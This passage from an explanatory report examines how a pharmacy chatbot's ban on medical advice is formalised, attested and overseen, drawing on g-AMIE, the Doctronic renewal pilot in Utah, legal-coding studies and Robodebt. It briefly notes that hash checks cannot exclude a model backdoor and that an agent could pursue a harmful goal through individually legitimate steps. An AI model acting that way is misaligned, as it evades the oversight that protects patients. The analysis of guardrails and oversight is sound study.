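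The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made this design a Proposed Standard in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a companion document on how programs should communicate with these logs was awaiting publication in late November. The same page lists 39 related documents. Many are individuals' proposals for AI, including one for recording when an AI system refuses a request, and these drafts are not IETF standards.

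W3C's Verifiable Credentials are well suited to representing the attester's licence. A medical board would issue Dr Marsh a signed credential, she would hold it, and the pharmacy would verify it. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes status lists that show whether an issuer has suspended or revoked a credential. The pharmacy would need to check such a list because the signature on a revoked licence is still mathematically valid. The overview also describes a newer specification for showing that an issuer is recognised, which would help to distinguish a real medical board from an invented one. Version 2.0 of the core format became a standard in May 2025 (Biometric Update, *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C standard*), and W3C published the first working draft of version 2.1 in April 2026.

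The choice of signature method has become more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they see no immediate threat to the public. The newer American post-quantum standards, which aim to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that three days before that announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant methods sooner and to make algorithms easy to replace.

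If a signature method is broken in five years, that poses little risk to a message approval that expires at midnight. But Dr Marsh's record may be needed as evidence in court in 2036, so a post-quantum signature seems the better choice for it. Salfeld-Nebgen's samples use Ed25519, an older method that isn't a post-quantum standard. For existing records, Alkhraishi and colleagues list a specification under which issuers publish compact fingerprints of old credentials, so that someone who later obtains the signing key can't pass off a forgery as one of them.

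### Integrity and truth

If every signature, hash and receipt is valid, the pharmacy can show that someone with Dr Marsh's key signed these exact words by a certain date and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the words are true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that being able to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims" in it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that registering a statement proves only who produced it, since issuers can make false statements by mistake or on purpose.

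Wasi and colleagues call the first property integrity and the second truthfulness. A developer could test a system on easy examples, sign the excellent results and have a record with perfect integrity. The main remedy Wasi and colleagues propose is to have independent auditors rerun the evaluation on the same hashed test data. This would expose a doctor who made up the figure of 40 misses. But rerunning the same easy messages would give the same flattering result, so the reviewer has to draw her own messages to check whether the test set was fair.

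A record can also be free of errors when the rule it documents is flawed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes this point about software that scores research proposals. Attestation can prove that the approved model applied the approved scoring criteria, but if the criteria favour a certain style of proposal, it proves only that the software favoured that style consistently. Similarly, the version 2.1 record had no errors on the day the chatbot sent the potassium message.

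Hashes have a similar limit with models. Tan and colleagues point out that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers. If the model had a backdoor before the pharmacy hashed it, the hash will still match every day.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub verifies only that a source signed a fact, so a careless source or a stolen key can let a false fact through. The hub also enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. And it can't tell whether an agent is pursuing a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate, just as a physician can follow every procedure and still prescribe for an improper purpose. The two warfarin messages, which named a customer's tablets and then mentioned that people usually stop them before surgery, are a milder case of this last problem.

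The hub governs only actions that someone has designated as risky, which may be the most serious limit for a chatbot. The pharmacy would ask for a doctor's signature only when its learned checks detect a recommendation. If they miss one, the message goes out as ordinary chat without reaching the hub. Strong cryptography around A therefore doesn't stop the 5% of forbidden messages that the checks on I, D and R miss.

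A log also omits anything that nobody submits, and Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can register some of their statements and withhold others. For example, a pharmacy could ask five doctors to test version 2.1 and register only the most favourable result. The pharmacy could rule this out by registering the doctors' names, the test set's hash and the pass mark before the test begins, so that a missing result would be obvious. One of the individual proposals on the IETF's list covers fixing evaluation criteria before a test in this way.

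## How have medical AI systems built this way performed?

The pharmacy and Dr Marsh are invented, but at least two real projects divide medical decisions between software and physicians in a similar way. Google's g-AMIE withholds individualised medical advice until a physician authorises it. In Utah, software from Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions, and physicians are supposed to check fewer of its decisions as the trial goes on.

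### How Google tested g-AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Their study combined a written definition of individualised advice, an automated check and a physician's authorisation, so it is probably the closest published match to the pharmacy's design.

The study used 60 invented cases. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to handle independently, and the rest did not. An actor played each patient three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 doctors were early in their careers, and all 40 human clinicians worked under the same ban as g-AMIE. The actors' scripts included worries and questions about diagnoses, which tested to some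 extent whether g-AMIE and the clinicians would keep to the ban.

After each chat, g-AMIE or the clinician wrote a case summary and a draft message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed these drafts without knowing whether software or a person had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Nineteen other doctors then rated the chats, the drafts and the reviewers' edits.

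### The guardrail agent

g-AMIE's instructions forbid advice, but Vedadi and colleagues did not rely on instructions alone, since a worried patient may press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may oblige. That is why the separate guardrail agent checks each reply. Its limit of three rewrites per turn is there so that the patient isn't kept waiting. (A pharmacy that copied this limit would need a fixed message to send if the third version still contained advice.)

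To tune the guardrail agent, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE consultations on a five-point scale. The students agreed on 80% of the turns. The team averaged the labels from only the two students who agreed most often, and put 11 of the labelled turns into the agent's prompt as examples. The agent matched the labels on 95.96% of the remaining turns.

That figure probably overstates the agent's performance. Dropping the third student removed much of the disagreement without showing who was right, and the team used the same consultations to compare different prompts. The figure is also per turn, and the consultations averaged about 13 labelled turns. If errors were independent, the agent would misjudge at least one turn in about 40% of consultations, though some of those errors would be false alarms.

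### Did g-AMIE keep to the ban?

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Drafts accepted by the overseeing doctor, some after edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Cases where edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

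g-AMIE failed in 6 of its 60 consultations. For a ban that is meant to be absolute this is a poor result, since a service with 10,000 consultations a month would have about 1,000 failures. But the raters did not consider any of the six to be definite advice. They were doubtful cases, and at least some of the 10% therefore reflects the vagueness of the definition as well as mistakes by the software. Only one rater judged each consultation on this point, and another might have counted four failures or nine.

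The sample is also small. With 6 failures in 60, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%. No definite breaches were found, but their true rate could still be up to about 5%. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than g-AMIE by a single consultation.

Counting replies instead of consultations makes the same result look much better. Raters found only one piece of advice in most of the six consultations. If g-AMIE's chats were about as long as the ones the students labelled, fewer than 1% of its replies broke the rule. A company could honestly advertise either figure, but the rate per consultation matters more to patients because they could act on a single bad recommendation.

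The doctors' lapses were clearer. One doctor, interviewing a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine, said they would order blood work and that it was important to adjust the dose. The overseeing doctor had not yet confirmed the plan. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think. None of the clinicians had trained for this kind of interview, so the study offers little evidence of how well doctors could follow such a rule with practice.

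g-AMIE did not keep to the ban by asking less. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the cases' checklists, while neither human group got above 52%. An automated rater found that its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors.

The physician's authorisation does not address the 10%, because the physician reads the case after the chat has ended. By then, the patient has already seen any advice that got past the guardrail agent.

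### What the physicians' sign-off added

The overseeing doctors accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 draft messages. They seem to have read the drafts, since they edited many and saw no clinically significant reason to change the message in only 55% of cases. But according to the independent raters, the edits made the diagnosis worse in 13 cases (21.7%), improved it in 4, and made it neither better nor worse in the other 43. The raters also thought the doctors had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

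Some of this may be a statistical effect. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already rated highly, so a change could lower their ratings further than it could raise them. The doctors were also new to the software, and they and the raters may have judged plans with different clinics in mind.

The edits did improve the advice on follow-up, and the doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had got wrong or made up. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

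So a doctor's signature on a message shows that somebody accepts responsibility for it, but it is weak evidence that the message is better than the software's draft. The pharmacy could ask its doctors to confirm specific facts, such as the patient's symptoms and current medicines, and to give a reason whenever they change a diagnosis. It should also keep both the software's draft and the doctor's version, so that an independent reviewer can check whether the changes help.

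Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies. Doctors also said in interviews that editing g-AMIE's long notes was mentally demanding.

### AMIE with real patients

Actors working from scripts with known answers are easier to interview than patients, and a text chat leaves out the physical examination. Most later AMIE studies also used actors. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 simulated cases that ran over several visits, and specialists judged its management reasoning to be no worse than the doctors'. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* tested a video version in live consultations with actors.

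The exception is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial at a Boston clinic where 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version was not under g-AMIE's ban, and at the end of the chat it told patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, and suggested that they discuss them with their doctor. The pharmacy's rule V would forbid those messages.

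Instead of prior authorisation, a physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and could stop it for any of four reasons, including potential clinical harm. The physicians never stopped a chat, but they stepped in with remarks three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who did not know the source found its diagnoses and plans about as good as those of the patients' own clinicians, but its plans were less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had more information, since they could examine patients and read their records.

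Having no stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so the trial did not test how AMIE handles a case like the man with chest pain. Halfway through, the team switched to a faster model to reduce delays, and a release attestation like the one Dr Marsh signed would have lapsed at that point.

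Physicians also don't always read what they receive. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported having had no chance to look at the AMIE transcript or summary before the appointment. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with the healthcare company Included Health, and Google has since said that the trial has launched.

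### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah suspended part of its ban on unlicensed practice instead of building software to enforce it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For 12 months, with one possible extension, the state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its software authorise prescription renewals. Patients kept their right to sue.

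A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

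Some of these steps are close to exact checks, such as checking whether a drug is on the approved list of about 190. Others take judgement, such as deciding whether a patient's new dizziness is a side effect. The software must refer complex cases to a physician, as well as any that fall outside the guidelines or involve conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

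The agreement sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review a sample of 5–10% each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum result for moving from one phase to the next.

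One clause protects health professionals from discipline when their only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Their name is then not an attestation in any useful sense, because they have not judged whether the patient should keep taking the drug. Doctronic must tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system, which makes the name less misleading.

### What Utah has published

The state's early findings are mostly reassuring but limited. After about three months, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Where physicians and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk in its analyses as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence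 of benefits.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the software recommended about six or seven renewals that a physician did not agree with. A physician can stop such renewals in the first phase, but in the later phases they would go to the pharmacy.

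Physicians disagree with each other too, so a disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong. The 91% would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for how often two physicians agree about the same renewal. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. The state has started an independent review.

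### Critics and defenders

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April letter asking for a suspension. They warned that patients who keep renewing without a clinician reassessing them may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because medical professionals had vetted it and a physician was approving every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the board's main worry about what happens when physicians stop approving each renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully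 automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Defenders have a stronger argument about access. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in JAMA Health Forum, describes the pilot as a measured step that addresses provider shortages and cost. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. It adds that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, and that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. The pilot has not yet been shown to get more people to take their medicines.

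The same memorandum supports some of the critics' case. A dispensing record does not show recent blood tests, a new pregnancy or newly diagnosed kidney disease, and the office concedes that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their health records rather than requiring it, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

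The drug list also needed more work. Clinicians had removed some riskier drugs before launch, but members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about others. The office then proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding and physician visits for several blood thinners. It also proposed a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, even though the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. An independent reviewer can find gaps like these before launch, and the licensing board would have been an obvious choice.

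Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office proposed deleting that clause and a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. Without such changes, the company could let its software make decisions normally made by a physician without accepting a physician's responsibility for them.

### Who decides what, and when

| | What software decides | What a physician does | When |
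|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE, simulated | Whether a reply contains advice | Authorises the diagnosis and plan | Before the patient gets them |
| AMIE in Boston | Which possible diagnoses to mention | Watches and can stop the chat | During the chat |
| Doctronic, first 250 patients | Whether to recommend renewal | Approves each renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Doctronic, next 1,000 patients | Whether to renew | Reviews each renewal | Afterwards |
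| Doctronic, later patients | Whether to renew | Reviews 5–10% of renewals | Monthly |

In the pharmacy's terms, component A is satisfied for g-AMIE's final messages and for Doctronic's first 250 patients. After those 250 patients, the state's waiver replaces the clinician's authorisation for any case the software does not refer to a physician. A later review can show that the software repeats a mistake, but by then the patient may have been taking the tablets for weeks.

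The two systems also need different information. g-AMIE's guardrail agent can check whether a reply contains advice by reading the conversation. Doctronic's software has to assess whether a drug is still right for a patient, and the most important fact may be a kidney test result that the patient never mentions and that no dispensing record contains.

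## Does the decomposed rule still mean what its authors intended?

Utah's officials thought Doctronic's software met the standard of care for renewing prescriptions, but the state's medical licensing board doubted it. The pharmacy could have a similar dispute about V. Its managers asked for "no medical advice" and got a formula with five components. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count and then check that the formula still does what those people wanted.

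### Whose intent counts

If the ban comes from a statute, the legislature's intent counts, and courts decide what it was. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, quote a leading Australian case, which held that judges must give a provision the meaning the legislature "is taken to have intended". Judges work that meaning out from the text, its context and its purpose, not by asking legislators what they meant. People who turn a statute into software don't have that authority, so a company that decomposes Illinois's AI therapy law produces only its own reading, which a court can reject.

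If the ban is the company's own, the drafter can ask the managers who wrote it how they meant it to apply to a hard case. Australian courts, by contrast, can't advise on what a law means until someone brings them a real dispute. The managers may have wanted different things, though. A disclaimer might satisfy a lawyer who wanted to avoid lawsuits, but it wouldn't satisfy a pharmacist who was worried about wrong doses.

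Doctors also have some claim to say what the rule means, because the managers borrowed words like "diagnosis" from them. A doctor might say that "Your rash and fever look like measles" is only a suspicion until a laboratory confirms it. The managers probably want to stop the message anyway, since a customer would act on it. Doctors should therefore advise on the medicine, while the managers decide what "diagnosis" covers in their own ban. If a rule refers to the law, as OpenAI's clause on advice that "requires a license" does, legislatures and courts make part of that decision.

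### Why no wording settles every case

Even managers who agree with each other can't write down everything they want. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Cars are plainly vehicles, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars might not be. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's later book *The Concept of Law*, uses the term *open texture* for the way any rule eventually runs into cases that its wording doesn't settle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

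1. A rule for many people has to use general words, because nobody can instruct each person separately.
2. General words have clear cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, and doubtful ones that share only some features with the clear ones.
3. Guidelines for interpretation can reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they consist of general words too.
4. The authors of a rule can't foresee every combination of facts.
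5. They therefore haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.
6. So when such a case comes up, somebody has to make a choice, which can be reasonable without following from the wording.

Better drafting helps with doubts about language. It does nothing for managers who have never thought about a case.

When the managers wrote "no medical advice", they were presumably thinking about doses and diagnoses, not about a man whose chest hurts. Once the drafter raised his case, the managers had to choose between keeping the chatbot out of medicine and getting him help, and they added the emergency exception, E. Suppose a woman with the same pain writes from an island where an ambulance takes three hours, and asks whether her husband should drive her to the ferry. The doctors' list for E includes calling an ambulance but nothing about driving, so V forbids an answer, although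 nobody decided that she shouldn't get one.

The message also exposes a gap in Hart's account. The doubtful cases in the park are ones where the word itself is unclear, but telling this man to call an ambulance is clearly a medical recommendation, so the wording of the ban covers it even though the purpose doesn't. In Lon Fuller's summary of Hart, reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page, the judge applies a word's standard meaning "whatever its purpose" and considers the purpose only in the penumbra. Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, used a similar example, a military truck that a group wants to set up in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts that Fuller drew from it the sweeping conclusion that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself.

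The pharmacy doesn't need to accept Fuller's whole conclusion. Few would dispute that both the wording and the purpose of the ban cover "Two of your 500 mg tablets every six hours is fine." But a drafter who tests only borderline wording will miss cases like the ambulance message, so the drafter must also test messages that the wording clearly covers.

Hart also warned against freezing a rule's meaning by treating some features of the clear cases as necessary and sufficient. That makes decisions predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark". Defining V by I, D and R freezes the rule in this way. Hart thought fixing a rule's meaning this way was acceptable when one feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing, where the exceptions are few and easy to state. A ban on claiming to hold a medical licence is probably like that, since the managers would hardly ever want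 the chatbot to make that claim, but recommendations are much more varied.

### Do people decompose the same law in the same way?

If Hart is right, people who separately turn the same law into precise conditions should make different choices. Witt and colleagues tested this in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants, who converted parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a language for machine-readable rules. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms, then went back to working alone, this time on the sections about what copyright covers and what infringes it.

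The average overlap between two coders' terms rose from 4.27% to 57.64%. The overlap between their complete rules rose only from 0% to 1.01%, so agreeing on vocabulary barely increased agreement on the logic. Some of the mismatch was stylistic, and the figures improved once the researchers standardised names and tenses.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) tried a stricter method on the same Act. They trained eight students in Dhaka to split each sentence into parts (such as subject, predicate and object), build terms from those parts, and only then write the rules. The students worked in two groups of four, first with the researchers monitoring them and then independently on other sections.

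| | Terms, as written | Terms, after tidying or matching by meaning | Rules, as written | Rules, after tidying or matching by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt, working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Witt, after agreeing on terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Bhuiyan, working independently | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Bhuiyan, with monitoring | 88.9% | 97.53% | 86.7% | 97.33% |

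Both studies are very small. Witt and colleagues had three participants and gave them different sections each week so that they wouldn't improve through familiarity. That was sensible, but it means nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the meeting and how much from easier sections. Bhuiyan and colleagues' best figures come from sessions where the researchers were present and may have steered both groups to the same answers. When the groups worked independently, fewer than two in five of their rules matched even in meaning.

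Coders can also agree and be wrong. The Copyright Act has an exception for "research or study". One coder in the first study made this a single term, while another split it into eight. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single term may well be wrong. If all three coders had used it, they would have agreed perfectly and probably made the same mistake.

Two coders can also encode the same provision differently without either being wrong. To exclude computer programs from a rental right, one coder put "not a computer program" into a single rule and another wrote three rules with the same effect. A comparison of the texts counts this as a difference and gives no more weight to an error that matters. For example, one coder encoded a list of five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider but left out the obligation to consider them.

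Comparing decisions avoids some of these problems. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, had 14 people encode seven Italian legal texts, then compared the software's decision on each scenario with the one a person would reach. On average, 6% of the scenarios produced errors, though the researchers admit that this makes the results look better than they are, because the same people encoded both the laws and the scenarios.

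In one scenario, a man poisons the brother who has mistreated him for years. The participants reached contradictory conclusions because one of them thought the provocation should count in the poisoner's favour. Software that matched that person's decision would have contradicted the others. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes more generally that every encoding is an interpretation, and that some legal systems may offer no authoritative version to compare it with. The pharmacy, however, can compare V with the decisions of the managers who wrote the ban.

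### Does a legal expert on the team help?

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) studied 15 teams as they turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that advises the public. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. The passage lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including those from fraud, child support, and student loans unless repayment would cause "undue hardship". Courts treat each debt separately, and legal scholars had argued that rules with this kind of clear structure are easy to program.

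Thirteen of the 15 tools got it wrong. Eight of the nine teams without a legal expert made the error, as did five of the six teams with one, but these numbers are too small to show whether the expert made any difference. Several teams believed that someone who had committed fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't seem right but was how the text seemed to read.

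The legal experts mostly understood the law, but its meaning got lost when they passed it on, usually as an outline or flowchart. One flowchart stopped as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, so she would never have learned about relief for her student loans. When a legal expert noticed a fault in another tool, his partner replied that any problem lay in the written questions, and they left the tool unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the legal expert took no part in testing. The one mixed team that succeeded kept going back to the law, and its legal expert learned enough about programming to write the instructions as "if" and "else".

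None of the teams without a legal expert recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase to the user, two copied a definition from disability law, and one left it out and treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. Five of the six teams with a legal expert tried to make the phrase precise and ended up stricter than the courts. Some replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who lived above it. Another team's tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food or water, but courts allow debtors a few comforts, such as a pet.

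The participants didn't notice. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six legal experts were willing to put their tool on a public advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the legal experts, would also have let court clerks record its output as the outcome of real cases.

These were students who finished in about three hours, so a company with months ought to do better. But the same thing could easily happen at the pharmacy. A doctor writes "signs of a heart attack" in the list for E and goes back to her patients. An engineer wants something more definite and changes it to "chest pain and arm pain". A woman with pain in her chest and jaw then gets no ambulance message, and neither the doctor nor the engineer knows why.

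### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known case of software correctly applying the wrong rule. Welfare entitlements depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system took a year's income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over the whole year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing, and would send her a debt notice. The division is correct, and testing the software against its specification would reveal no fault. A caseworker who knew the law and had her payslips would find the error in minutes.

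According to Witt and colleagues, the government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. They describe the legal errors as inadvertent, but research that Escher and colleagues cite attributes them to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money. The developers could have used standards that lawyers and state officials had presented, but preferred an efficient design. If that is right, clearer communication would not have been enough, because people in charge sometimes prefer the wrong rule. The pharmacy's managers might also prefer a definition of R that a simple pattern can check.

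### Four ways to lose the meaning

Robodebt replaced fortnightly income, which was what mattered under the law, with average income, a *proxy* that is easier to measure and usually close to it. Average income is a fair guide to fortnightly income when someone has a steady job, but a very poor one when they have just lost it. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it defined R as "names a drug and a number".

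A drafter can also forget an exception, as happened with the airline rule that blocked cabin upgrades. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot to read out the label on her own prescription, and it answers, "Take one tablet in the morning." No pharmacy manager would want to forbid this answer, but V does, because it is personal, it tells her to take a medicine, and her doctor signed only the prescription, not the chatbot's message. V would allow it only if somebody arranged for labels to count as authorisations.

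An automated check can miss context that the customer has. Suppose a customer opens the chat from the page for her own prescription and asks how many pills she should take. The reply is "The usual dose is two a day." A check that reads only the reply would classify it as general information. She reads it as her own dose, although her doctor prescribed one a day because of her kidneys. This would be a small example of a problem that Huggins, Bellamy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constructing digital compliance*, where they argue that literal coding without context leads to incomplete and ineffective compliance software.

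Finally, messages that are harmless individually can together amount to advice, as the two warfarin messages did. The managers were thinking about what a customer learns from a whole conversation, but the drafter wrote components that apply to one message at a time.

A forgotten exception makes the ban too broad, and customers may complain. Checks that miss the context, or the combined effect of several messages, usually let prohibited advice through, and a customer who is pleased with the answer has no reason to report it.

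### Which remedies work

The pharmacy could attach a *purpose clause* to V, under which the purpose prevails wherever it conflicts with the formula. This can help a pharmacist decide what to do with a blocked message, but it gives the software nothing to compute. It also doesn't help the pharmacist when the managers' own aims conflict. They want the ban to stop customers from acting on unchecked advice, but they also want customers to get help in an emergency. Those aims conflict for the woman on the island, and a clause that only restates them doesn't establish which takes priority.

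Translating the formula back into prose takes little effort and catches a different kind of error. Somebody who hasn't seen the original ban writes out what V means in ordinary English, and the managers read it. If V were missing its brackets, the translation would begin, "The chatbot may never tell you what illness you have, even if your doctor has approved the message." A manager would object to that at once, but might not have spotted a missing bracket in the formula. Escher and colleagues' transcripts offer some support for the idea. When computer scientists repeated the instructions aloud, they often got them wrong, and the legal experts could then correct them. But a translation covers only what is in the formula, so it will omit prescription labels if the drafter never thought of them, and it can't show how the learned checks behave.

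Appeals bring in cases that nobody thought of. Whenever the chatbot withholds an answer, it can offer the customer a way to reach a pharmacist, who can answer the question and record whether the rule was wrong. Escher and colleagues note that automated legal systems rarely include a route for appeal, and that people have died while waiting for someone to restore healthcare that software had cut off. An appeal is little help to the man with chest pain unless somebody answers it immediately. Appeals also miss cases where the rule wrongly let advice through, since people don't appeal against advice they were glad to get.

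Hart's argument implies that V needs scheduled revision. Each unforeseen case forces the managers to decide something they had left open, and those decisions should go into the next version. Without a scheduled date, the pharmacy will revise V only after somebody has been hurt, as it did after the potassium message. Frequent revision adds work, though, because every change voids the attestation and requires new tests.

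None of these remedies measures how closely V follows the managers' wishes. To measure this, the managers have to decide a set of cases before they see the decomposition, because if they see V first, they will tend to justify its answers. A reviewer who writes her own version of V can also find gaps, but she may misread the managers in the same way the drafter did.

### A test on 50 cases

The drafter first freezes the definitions and gives them a version number. Someone else then collects 50 conversations the drafter has never seen, including plain cases, borderline ones, and cases like the ambulance message, where the rule's wording and purpose may call for different decisions. Two managers separately decide whether each final message should go out, write down their reasons, and then resolve any disagreements. A pharmacist who took no part in the drafting applies V by hand, so that software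 errors don't affect the result.

Suppose the results are:

| | V forbids | V permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers forbid | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Managers permit | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 50 |

V agrees with the managers on 43 of the 50 cases, or 86%. The managers forbid 40% of the messages and V forbids 42%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.516. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

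> (0.86 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.71

*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), in which two people classified the contents of software projects, required a kappa of at least 0.60 before the two could work independently. V would meet that threshold, but it would also let through 3 of the 20 messages that the managers want to stop. With so few cases, the true share of such messages that it lets through could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. A pass mark based on kappa alone is therefore too lenient for a medical ban.

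V's score of 43 should be compared with how often the managers agreed with each other before they conferred. If they gave the same answer on 46 of the 50 cases, V is not far behind. If they agreed on only 35, the ban has no settled meaning for V to match, and they should agree on one first. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of how people communicate in a repeated game, similarly compared its automated classifier with the agreement between two human coders.

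The seven disagreements are more useful than the percentage. Suppose V wrongly permits two "usual dose" replies on prescription pages and one pair like the warfarin messages, and wrongly forbids two prescription labels, the advice about the ferry, and a suggestion to keep a blood pressure log. The drafter can add an exception for labels, give the checks the page the customer came from, and specify that keeping a log is not an intervention, but a doctor has to judge the advice about the ferry.

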